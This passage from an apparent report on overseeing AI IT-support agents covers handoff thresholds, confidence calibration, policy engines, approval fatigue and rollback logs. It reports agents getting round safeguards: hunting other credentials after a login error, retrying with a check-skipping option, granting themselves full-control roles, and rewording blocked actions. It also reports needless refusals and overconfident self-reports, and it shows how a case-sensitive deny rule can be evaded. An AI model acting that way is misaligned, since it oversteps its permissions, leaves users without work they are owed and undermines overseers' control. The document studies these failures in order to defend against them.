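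Its other weakness is that a quick check catches less. Suppose that reviewers stop half of the harmful answers when they have three minutes and 80% when they have ten. Both rates are guesses, but they allow a comparison for the same month, with 50 harmful answers, 40 of them about access:

| Arrangement | Technicians' time | Harmful answers stopped | Harmful answers that reach employees |
|---|---|---|---|
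| Approve all 10,000 answers, three minutes each | 500 hours | 25 | 25 |
| Approve only the 400 answers about access, ten minutes each | 67 hours | 32 | 18 |
| Inspect 300 random sessions afterwards, ten minutes each | 50 hours | 0 | 50 |

Review by risk does best here. It takes less than a seventh of the time that full review does, and 9,600 employees get their answer immediately. Sampling stops no bad answers that month, although what it finds can prevent a repeat. Sampling would not have helped in the Meta incident, which was over in two hours.

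The ranking depends on the guesses. If the three-minute check caught more than 64% of harmful answers, full review would stop more of them than review by risk. Review by risk also needs a filter that identifies the risky answers. If the filter picked out only 31 of the 40 harmful answers about access, reviewers would stop about 25, no better than full review.

A filter that sorts requests by topic could easily miss that many. The answer to a harmless-looking question, such as why a report won't load, may be to change who can read the database behind it. The filter should therefore examine what the answer tells the employee to do, and send to a technician anything that changes access, deletes data or switches off a security check. The monthly sample should come from the answers the filter let through. In this example only 10 of those 9,600 are harmful, so a sample of 300 would include one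 about every three months. That is slow, but each one would reveal a kind of risk the filter doesn't yet cover.

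## A support system that learns when to hand over to a person

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a system that estimates how likely it is to be right at each important step and leaves the doubtful steps to a person. A filter that picks out risky answers doesn't make this estimate. The system works in a bank's support chat, where customers rather than employees ask for help. The work still resembles IT support, because staff read a complaint, open the right procedure, fill in forms and reply.

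### From watching to acting

First, software records every click, form entry and message by the staff, along with what was on the screen at the time, typically for a week. Hand-written rules turn each screen into a short structured text containing the last 30 chat messages, the customer's profile and the open procedure. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to predict the next action from that text.

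In the second stage, this action model suggests steps to the staff. Harmless steps, such as opening a page, can run automatically. A staff member has to approve critical steps, such as sending a message or ending the chat. If she rejects one, she does the step her own way, and the system records both the rejection and the correction.

These decisions are the training data for a second model, the critic. It receives the same text plus the proposed step and outputs one word, "accept" or "reject". The probability it assigns to "accept" is the step's score. In the third stage, the system carries out a critical step only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise a staff member takes over, and the system later resumes from the screen as that person left it.

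The team sets the threshold so that staff accepted at least a target share, such as 90%, of the past suggested steps that scored above it. Suppose the critic scores 1,000 past suggestions. Of the 600 that score above 0.8, staff accepted 510, or 85%. Of the 400 that score above 0.9, they accepted 368, or 92%. A threshold of 0.9 meets the target but sends 200 more steps to people than a threshold of 0.8 would. The team then adjusts the threshold on live chats, where at first a person confirms the end of every session and can repair earlier mistakes.

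If the agent meets a 90% target for acceptable steps, only 59% of sessions with five independent critical steps would have no unacceptable step.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of correctness. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37% had been acceptable. For instance, staff had wanted softer wording or an optional extra check. Another 43% were real errors by the model. The team didn't count wrong suggestions that staff accepted, which the critic would also learn from.

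### Coverage, quality and time saved

The team ran three experiments that randomly assigned customers to groups. Staff time is the average per customer, and a chat that the system completes alone counts as zero.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Staff time before | Staff time after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, then selective automation | 15,500 | 227 s | 139 s | −39% |
| Older scripted chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 125 s | 105 s | −16% |
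| Person confirms the end of each chat, then no confirmation | 17,000 | 188 s | 150 s | −20% |

The paper gives the last change as 25%, but its own times work out at 20%.

The system completed 45% of sessions without handing them over to a person. That figure is closer to a deflection rate than a resolution rate, because a chat counts as automated if the customer stops replying, and a later message from the same customer starts a new session.

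The quality check is more convincing. Each day, trained evaluators scored 400 chats from each group on a 100-point scale, with three people scoring each chat without knowing how the bank had handled it. They deducted points for failing to escalate and for transferring a customer wrongly. The scores showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, but the paper doesn't publish them, so a small loss of quality is possible.

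It is also unclear how much the system can do without human approval. The main text describes the system carrying out critical steps by itself, including sending messages, but the ethics statement requires human approval for every message to a customer. That requirement is hard to reconcile with 45% of sessions needing no human involvement. Messages were the system's weak point. Staff accepted only 51% of suggested messages, compared with 92% of suggested transfers and 87% of suggested clicks.

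Borovkov and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. The trained action model predicted 65% of actions and their details correctly, compared with 33% for the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, working from a written prompt. The prompt didn't contain the bank's procedures, so the gap mostly shows the value of local knowledge. Adding 40,000 staff corrections to the training data raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 15% to 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other cases. The model still got about three-quarters of the previously rejected cases wrong, so it needed a way to hand them over to a person.

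The critic is worth having, though it improves precision only modestly. Replacing it with the action model's own confidence lowered precision, the share of verdicts that were right, from 74.7% to 70.8%.

### Changed screens and changed facts

Every day, automatic rules check the recorded sessions for unknown buttons and fields and alert the team if too many sessions fail. Fixed rules also stop the system if it starts repeating itself. The team divides requests by topic and trains a separate action model and critic for each. Topics with little data stay at the suggestion stage. If acceptance, customer satisfaction or repeat contacts worsen for one topic, the system stops acting alone on that topic until the team has collected new corrections, retrained both models and reset the threshold.

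These safeguards should catch a change to the screen sooner than a change to the facts the agent relies on. When the accountant's network team replaced the VPN certificate, the button for installing certificates stayed the same. An action model trained on last month's tickets would still choose `vpn-2025.pem`, and the critic would score that choice highly because technicians had always accepted it. The change request for the new certificate should therefore also make VPN requests require human approval again.

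Full automation also leaves the critic without new training data, because nobody accepts or rejects the system's steps once it handles a topic alone. A desk can prevent this by sending a small random share of high-scoring steps to a technician anyway.

### What a mistake costs

The right threshold depends on the damage a wrong action would do. Let *p* be the chance that the action succeeds, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *H* the cost of a handoff. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, so it is cheaper than a handoff when

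(1 − *p*)*W* < *H*, which means *p* > 1 − *H*/*W*.

Suppose a handoff costs $20 in technician time and waiting. If a wrong VPN setting costs $200 in lost work, the agent should act alone only when *p*, the probability that its action is correct, is above 0.90. If a wrong action could destroy a department's files at a cost of $20,000, *p* must be above 0.999.

The formula assumes that *p* is accurate, that a correct action costs nothing and that the technician is always right. If the technician makes the same mistake with probability *e*, a handoff costs *H* + *eW*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *e* − *H*/*W*. With *e* at 2%, the two thresholds become 0.88 and 0.979. The formula also treats mistakes as separate events. An agent that reads one wrong article may break 500 laptops in a morning, and the total damage can be far more than 500 times the cost of breaking one.

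The 0.999 threshold is very hard to validate. By the same calculation as for clean samples of finished sessions, 29 successes without a failure are fair evidence that an agent's success rate is above 0.90, but showing that it is above 0.999 takes 2,995. One failure raises that number to about 4,700. If the desk gets ten such requests a week, collecting 2,995 takes almost six years, and by then the company will have replaced the model, the articles and probably the system.

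Reducing *W* is usually easier. If a tested backup can restore the department's files within minutes, a wrong deletion may cost $200, and the threshold drops back to 0.90. Nobody can undo the exposure of a salary list, so an action that could expose one should go to a person whatever the score.

### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask the model how sure it is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* by giving three coding agents 100 programming tasks. The model that did each task then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

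| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered them by about the same amount for good work as for bad. To be useful for choosing what to hand over, the estimates also have to be higher for successes than for failures. A reviewer that gave 35% every time would be right on average but useless for that choice. When one successful and one failed task are picked at random, GPT-5.2 Codex's ordinary review gives the successful one the higher estimate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

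Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% on a question-answering test, while its accuracy was about 82%. Almost all its answers had confidence scores above 90%, so a 90% threshold for handoff would have sent very few to a person. The scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 matched its accuracy more closely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 percentage points for the best models and 5 for a human tester.

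Good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5's highest confidence level was off by only about 5 points on proof problems. The same model's average estimate was 34 points too high on Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks.

A support desk therefore has to calibrate scores on its own tickets. It can group past answers by stated confidence and count how many solved the problem. If answers with a score of 98 succeeded 82% of the time, the desk should treat that score as an 82% chance of success, which is too low for the agent to act alone when a mistake costs $200. This works only if answers with higher scores succeed more often. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that ChatGPT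 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances on 100 open mathematical conjectures but tended to give higher scores to the ones it resolved.

Training can also improve the scores. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on simulated household tasks. At each step the model output a confidence *c*, and much of its reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. That part of the reward is highest on average when *c* equals the true chance of success. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained model's confidence scores could identify tasks it would probably fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. Such scores may be more useful for deciding which kinds of request to give an agent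 than for catching an individual bad repair.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

An agent that works from documents should abstain from answering or acting when it lacks grounds to do so. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. A notice that the VPN certificate changed on Sunday is relevant to the accountant's question but insufficient if it doesn't explain where to get the new file.

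Giving a model passages can make it less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of Joren and colleagues' questions without any passages and 52% with them. That model is two years old, but some current products also answer when they should decline. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems on questions their knowledge bases couldn't answer. Google's Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, while two other products answered in 9 and 12. The paper attributes such errors mainly to each product's policy on when to decline, which a buyer can test before signing a contract.

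*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues for checking whether the passages contain enough evidence before the model answers, because a model that lacks evidence often answers from what it learned in training. In Joren and colleagues' tests, a separate model correctly judged whether the passages were sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Combining such a check with the answering model's confidence worked at least as well as using confidence alone.

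However, a sufficiency check can't detect that a passage is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) instructed three small models to abstain if they had too little information. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage contained a false answer, and most of those answers repeated the falsehood. Last year's VPN article would pass the same check, so it still needs an expiry date or a version label.

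### Triggers that need no score

Some handoffs shouldn't depend on an estimate at all, because ordinary software can detect the reason for them.

| Trigger | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| The employee asks for a person | A button that is always visible, or a request in the chat |
| No source covers the question | No passage survives the relevance and sufficiency checks |
| A fix has failed twice | Two failed tests in the session log |
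| The request exceeds the agent's authority | The action is not on a fixed list of permitted ones |
| Many employees report the same fault | Tickets about one system are well above the usual number |

The bank's older chatbot already handed over when a customer asked for an operator or pressed a button marked "issue not resolved". The agent should hand over at the first request, because people who give up inflate the deflection rate without getting their problem solved.

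Two failed fixes are a reasonable limit because each failure makes the agent's diagnosis less likely to be right. Suppose the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, a fix based on a right diagnosis works 90% of the time, and a fix based on a wrong one never works. After one failure, the chance that the diagnosis is right falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.20), or 29%. After a second, independent failure, it falls to about 4%, and further attempts mostly waste the employee's time and leave more changes to undo.

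The limit on authority applies however confident the model is. So does the need to verify the identity of anyone who asks to get back into a locked account.

For the last trigger, the desk needs to know its normal ticket rate. If it usually gets two VPN tickets an hour and they arrive independently, eight or more in an hour would happen by chance about once in 900 hours. An alert at eight tickets would have reached the network team long before the accountant's thirtieth colleague complained.

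### Finding urgent tickets in a queue

Counting tickets by system misses faults that people describe in different words, and even a single ticket can be urgent. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for both these faults and urgent tickets in the support queue of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service. Human support staff talk with the customers, who are mostly reporting technical problems, while the software follows the conversations and alerts the engineers or managers who should step in.

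The system checks the ticket again after each new exchange, because a customer may not mention the serious part until late in the conversation. A language model writes out its reasoning and assigns the ticket to a category such as system failure, complaint or asset loss. Tickets in the category "Others" are not escalated. For the rest, the model summarises the problem, and software compares the summary's embedding with those of tickets already escalated. If one is similar enough, the system groups the new ticket with it without sending a second alert, and the model rewrites the shared description to cover both.

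From August to December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012. Staff could vote on each alert, and about 81% of the 472 votes were approvals. The team fine-tuned the model on the earlier votes and tested it on 160 later tickets. Precision here is the share of escalations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of tickets needing escalation that the method escalated.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
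|---|---|---|
| Model with a prompt | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Prompt plus similar past tickets | 81.0% | 89.2% |
| Model fine-tuned on staff feedback | 81.8% | 91.2% |

The recall figures are too high because the test included only tickets that TickIt had escalated, which left out any urgent ticket it missed. If the votes are representative, about 1,630 of the 2,012 escalations were appropriate. If 1% of the other 18,054 tickets were also urgent, the live system's recall was about 90%, but if 5% were, it was 64%. A desk can estimate its own system's recall by having people read a random sample of the tickets that raised no alert.

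Tickets that TickIt escalated also took 39% less time to repair than tickets that people escalated. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have contained different problems.

Liu and colleagues found that customers' wording misled the model. Some customers exaggerated, and others described a serious fault so mildly that it raised no alert. The phrase "multiple instances have encountered errors" could mean a crisis on one product and a few routine retries on another. Grouping tickets can also go wrong when they share a symptom but not a cause. Among thirty employees who can't connect to the VPN, one may have lost access because security staff blocked a stolen laptop, and that ticket shouldn't wait for the new certificate.

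### What a technician needs to receive

TickIt's alert contains a summary of the problem and a link to the conversation. That is enough to judge urgency, but a technician who takes over a half-finished repair needs more. Suppose the agent has tried twice to fix the accountant's VPN:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | "The VPN was fine on Friday but has stopped working." She needs the payroll system by noon. |
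| Evidence | Laptop and VPN program versions, the exact error message, time of the last successful connection |
| Sources | "Gateway certificate rotation", confirmed by its owner on Sunday |
| Actions tried | 9:04, installed `vpn-2026.pem`, test connection failed; 9:07, restarted the VPN program, test failed again |
| Current state | New certificate on the laptop, old one still there, no other changes, accountant still offline |
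| Reason for the handoff | Two failed fixes |

Software should copy the actions, times and error messages from the system log. If the model writes them from memory, it may leave out a failed command or report a fix that never ran. A record of the current state matters most when the agent has stopped halfway, because a technician who doesn't know that two certificates are installed may add a third. The model's suggested cause can go at the end, marked as a guess, so that the technician reads the error message first.

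### Late and needless handoffs

When a handoff comes late, the employee loses working time and the technician may have to reverse several bad changes. An employee who has followed six useless instructions may also not have the patience to answer the technician's questions.

Needless handoffs lengthen the queue for technicians. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o refused over 60% of the answerable questions in a test with single documents. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured needless refusals at 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.5% for GPT-5. These are older models, but the range shows how much the choice of model can matter. On a desk with 400 answerable requests a day, the *LIT-RAGBench* rates would mean about 104 needless handoffs with Claude Sonnet 4 and 26 with GPT-5. At 15 minutes each, technicians would spend about 26 hours a day on them with Claude Sonnet 4 and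 6.5 hours with GPT-5.

The delay grows faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to finish a ticket is 1/(*capacity* − *arrivals*). If technicians can finish 20 tickets an hour and 16 arrive, the average is 15 minutes. Three needless handoffs an hour raise arrivals to 19 and the average to an hour. Urgent tickets are delayed too, unless the desk handles them first.

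A longer queue also lowers the threshold. If the wait raises the cost of a handoff from $20 to $60, the formula's threshold for a $200 mistake falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The agent would then act on weaker grounds just when technicians are too busy to notice its errors. A desk can avoid this by fixing its thresholds in advance and letting harmless requests wait. It can also hand the thirty VPN tickets to the network team as one fault, so that only one engineer has to work on them.

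## Amazon's VIGIL pilot and limits on what an agent may change

A fixed list of permitted actions matters most when an agent repairs computers itself. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, March 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes an agent that runs on the employee's own computer, looks for the fault and changes settings to fix it.

### From complaint to repair

When an employee types a complaint, VIGIL first diagnoses the problem with a limited set of tools that check, for example, when the computer last restarted, which programs use the most processor time and whether the network works. It then searches the company's IT articles and a collection of cases that support staff have solved. The diagnosis lets it search for "memory nearly full" rather than "my computer is slow". A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, turns the findings into a plan, which the agent carries out, checking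 the computer after each step.

VIGIL sometimes ends a session after the diagnosis. When one employee asked how to make her computer faster, it found the processor at 9% load and changed nothing. Ahuja and colleagues count this as a success, and it may be one, but a reading from a quiet moment doesn't rule out that the computer was slow earlier.

In another session, a laptop didn't respond after sleep and needed a forced restart. VIGIL changed the power-management settings, switched off fast startup and adjusted the advanced power options. It ran 11 commands, ten of which succeeded. The agent checked the system after each step, which can confirm that a setting has changed. But this fault appears only when the laptop wakes up, and the published summary doesn't mention a sleep test.

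### Allow, warn or deny

Before VIGIL runs a command that would change the computer, a policy engine compares the command with written rules. There are three possible outcomes, and the paper gives examples of each:

| Outcome | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `Get-Process`, which lists running programs | The command runs at once |
| Warn | `Stop-Process -Name chrome`, which closes the browser and perhaps unsaved work | The employee gets an explanation and must agree |
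| Deny | `format C:`, which erases the system disk | The engine blocks it, even if the employee would agree |

The rules sit outside the model because they have to hold when the model's judgement fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one coding agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, and another that failed a safety check and retried with an option that skipped it. A written instruction to be careful may not prevent such failures, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw emptied her inbox. A policy engine returns the same decision on `format C:` every time, and a company can test it before any employee uses the agent.

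However, a rule blocks only the commands its wording covers. One of VIGIL's published examples blocks commands that contain "net user" and "/add", a common way to create a Windows account. As printed, the rule is case-sensitive but Windows isn't, so `NET USER guest /ADD` would get past it. So would `New-LocalUser`, another command that creates an account. The deployed rules may be more thorough, but the paper doesn't explain what happens to a command that matches no rule.

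*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) recommends treating every unrecognised action as irreversible and making exceptions only for narrowly defined safe forms. Scripts are another reason to do this, because a command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). A support desk can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent a few fixed functions, such as `restart_audio_service`, instead of letting it write commands freely.

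### Small steps and reasons to stop

VIGIL works in small steps and chooses reversible actions where it can. In the sleep repair, if the agent changes three settings and the laptop then wakes properly, the fix could be due to one of the changes, two of them or all three. Making one change at a time and testing after each would identify the cause and leave no needless changes behind. This is impractical for a fault that appears once a week, but the agent should then at least record the three changes separately.

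A related system, STRATUS, saves the state before each stage of a repair and keeps a list of the actions it has taken. According to *POLAR* (2026), it measures the problem's severity to decide whether to keep or reverse each stage. An IT support agent could follow the same rule by undoing any step that leaves the computer worse off.

VIGIL hands over some repairs it can't finish. When an employee reported a dead headset microphone, the agent tried to restart the audio service but lacked administrator rights. It also found that Windows didn't detect the headset. It then stopped attempting repairs, suggested physical checks, recommended requesting administrator access to reinstall the drivers, and directed the employee to a vending machine for a replacement. Stopping was sensible because restarting more software was unlikely to fix a headset that Windows couldn't detect.

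The agent should also stop if the employee refuses consent or if it can't save the old setting before a change. It should call a technician after one block on any command in the deny tier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may look for a safer route after a block, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A support agent should have less freedom because a repair of 11 commands would never reach 20 blocks, and an agent that keeps rephrasing a forbidden command may eventually find one the deny tier misses, such as `New-LocalUser`.

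### What the pilot measured

The pilot lasted ten weeks and covered 100 Windows computers of a single HP type. Participants were to try VIGIL before contacting human support, and the team recorded 153 sessions. The team searched more than 60,000 past support cases to compare these sessions with technicians' work, and found similar cases for 60 sessions. The other 93 may have involved harder or less common problems.

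The paper's headline claim is that VIGIL "supports self-service resolution in 82% of matched cases". That figure is an estimate by a language model, which rated how likely VIGIL's guidance was to solve the problem based on a summary of each session. The model gave a rating of high confidence in 39% of cases and medium confidence in 43%. Medium meant the guidance was likely to help but might need follow-up, so the model predicted a clear fix in well under half of cases. The paper reports no check of whether the computers worked afterwards.

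The claim of 39% fewer "interaction rounds" compares two different units. VIGIL needed a median of 11 cycles, in which software reasons or calls a tool, while the matched human cases took 18 conversational turns. The percentage doesn't measure the benefit to the employee, who can describe the problem once and wait.

VIGIL's median diagnosis took 36.5 seconds. Nobody had timed the technicians' diagnoses, so Ahuja and colleagues took the median length of a human support contact, 26.5 minutes, and assumed that 10% of it was active diagnosis:

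0.10 × 26.5 × 60 = 159 seconds, and 159 / 36.5 ≈ 4.4

The claim that VIGIL is at least four times faster comes from this. If technicians spent 5% of the contact diagnosing, VIGIL would be about 2.2 times faster, and at 40% it would be about 17 times faster. It would be slower only if they spent less than 2.3%, so it probably was faster. But a quick diagnosis is useful only if it is right, and root-cause accuracy got the lowest of the model's five quality scores, 7.1 out of 10.

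Only 23 participants answered the final survey, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. They rated VIGIL's usability at 86.2 out of 100, against an industry average of 68, and their trust in it at 4.29 out of 5. The 16 who had sessions without a matching past case rated usability higher, at 89.2. Ahuja and colleagues take this as a sign that diagnosis on the device is useful in itself. The other seven must have averaged about 79, but seven people are too few to conclude much from.

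Ahuja and colleagues also don't report how many actions fell into each tier, how often employees refused consent, or whether any repair did damage or had to be reversed. A company would most need to know these things about the limits.

The pilot ran with a second part of the design, the self-improvement loop, switched off. The loop would use past sessions to revise the agent's memory, searches and prompts, and also its governance policies. The pilot therefore tested a system with fixed rules. If a company turns on the loop, a person should approve every change to those rules, as with SkillForge's rewrites.

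### What an employee can judge

VIGIL's two published examples of the warn tier, closing Chrome and installing 7-Zip, require different knowledge. Only the employee knows whether closing Chrome would lose a half-written form, but few employees can tell whether the version of 7-Zip being installed has a security flaw. Employees should decide about their own work and when a repair happens. Decisions about technical risk should be made by a technician or based on a list of programs the company has already approved.

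Describing an agent's actions in plain language does not reliably stop people from approving ones that go too far. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of these, although each prompt described the action in everyday words.

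Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions that came up. Letting employees write their own rules mostly postponed the decision, so a company should set the rules for its own computers.

A better prompt can improve the decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from the raw invoices.

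| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's original limits and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew that their job was to review them.

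On a support desk, the equivalent might be an agent that asks to send `diagnostics.zip` to the laptop's manufacturer. If the agent had earlier copied the employee's browser profile into that file, the prompt should show that the file contains her saved passwords. Software should determine this from its record of the files.

### When frequent prompts stop working

People who see frequent permission prompts approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after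 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was promoting an automatic check as the alternative, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than an employee with her own laptop. Still, developers report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, the share was still 61%.

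Approval prompts stop working as oversight once people learn that the answer is almost always yes. Suppose employees receive 1,000 prompts a week, ten of them for harmful changes. If they catch 5% of the harmful changes, nine or ten go through. If the company removes 900 harmless prompts and employees then catch 17%, about eight still go through. Reducing the number of prompts helps, but it can't replace blocking harmful changes or sending them to a technician.

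Asking users to approve a whole repair may work better than asking them to approve each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People seem to read plans, though some of those rejections are presumably about taste. For the sleep repair, the agent could use one prompt to list the three settings it would change, explain that the laptop may start more slowly, and ask whether now is a good time. The approval should cover only those changes, and a new plan should need new approval.

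Anthropic's automatic check, a language model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, it missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Such a check could run between a support agent's plan and its policy engine to catch mistakes, but the fixed rules should determine the final decision.

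### Requests for wider permissions

Eight VIGIL users left written comments, and several asked for the agent to have elevated permissions so that it could finish tasks by itself. Their request is understandable, because in the headset case the agent couldn't even restart the audio service. Software professionals in Salerno and colleagues' survey were warier, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

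The users are right that too little permission wastes time, but giving the agent general administrator rights is a poor remedy. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. VIGIL's policy engine runs on the same employee computer as the agent, so an agent with full rights might also be able to change the rules or delete the log.

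A company can instead grant the agent one function at a time. A small separate program with administrator rights could restart the audio service on request and do nothing else. The company could use the log to find which repairs most often fail for lack of permission and add functions for those first, provided it has tested how to undo them. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would justify more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

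### Undoing a change

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for reversing a change exactly: somebody has recorded the old state in full, whoever must restore it has the authority to do so alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Switching fast startup off can meet all three. Installing 7-Zip, one of VIGIL's examples of a reversible change, may not be exactly reversible if removing the program leaves settings behind. Opening a salary folder to the whole company no longer meets the third condition once somebody reads it.

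People also disagree about what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools, and when one of them reviewed 148 of these with AI help, only 75 matched the draft. A support desk should therefore test the undo procedure on a spare computer before it labels an action reversible.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a mechanism for rollback (undoing changes) in only 27 of 435 works. The survey explains that rollback is hard to add later because the agent must save the information needed for an undo when it acts. Ahuja and colleagues state that VIGIL logs every step, but they do not say whether the log includes the old values.

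For the sleep repair, the entry for one change might look like this:

| Part of the log | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Request and consent | "Laptop doesn't respond after sleep"; the exact plan the employee accepted at 10:12 |
| Source | Article on sleep faults, version of 3 March |
| Action | Exact command, computer, account that ran it, time |
| State before | Fast startup on |
| State after | Fast startup off, as read back from Windows |
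| Result | Command succeeded; laptop woke normally in two tests |
| Blocked or failed attempts | One command failed, with its full error message |
| Undo | Switch fast startup on, if it is still off |

The log needs to record more than the agent's commands. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rewrites an e-mail after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the final e-mail, nobody can tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around a rule. The log also needs to include the source for each change so that, if the article on sleep faults turns out to be wrong, the desk can find every laptop the agent changed because of it.

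The technician should undo the changes in reverse order, first checking that each setting still has the value the agent gave it. If the security team has since sent new power settings to every laptop, restoring a full copy of the old settings would erase that update. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same problem in their file tests, where restoring a saved copy removed another person's later work. If a value has changed again, the technician has to decide which version to keep.

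The undo screen should also list the actions that can't be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends this so that users don't think everything is reversible. A technician can restore a deleted setting but can't recall a file that the agent has already sent to the manufacturer.

Finally, the log shouldn't be stored only on the laptop, because the technician may be unable to reach it if a bad change stops the laptop from starting. The agent should copy each entry to a server before it makes the change and add the result afterwards, using an account that can't edit earlier entries. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking an action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. VIGIL can also work offline, when it can't copy entries to the server. It should then make only changes that can't prevent the computer from starting or reconnecting.

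## Meta's account assistant and requests to restore access

A policy engine like VIGIL's checks what a command would do, but a password reset is the same routine command whether the account's owner or a thief requests it. In April and May 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by requesting resets through Meta's AI support assistant. That assistant served the general public, but staff help desks get the same kind of request every day, and ITSM.tools lists password resets among the actions an agent can run unattended.

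### What went wrong at Instagram

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 and promised "faster and simpler" recovery for people locked out of their accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026). The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The misuse may have started earlier, since Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

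Meta reported 20,225 affected people to Maine. This figure is closer to a maximum, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* gives it as a minimum. It covers accounts without two-factor authentication where someone had reset the password through the tool and an outsider had probably got in. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* points out that the rightful owners may have made some of those resets.

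Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the fault in the same words as the notice to Maine. The system should have checked that an e-mail address already belonged to the account before sending a reset link to it, but didn't because of a bug in a "separate code path". According to Meta, the AI tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

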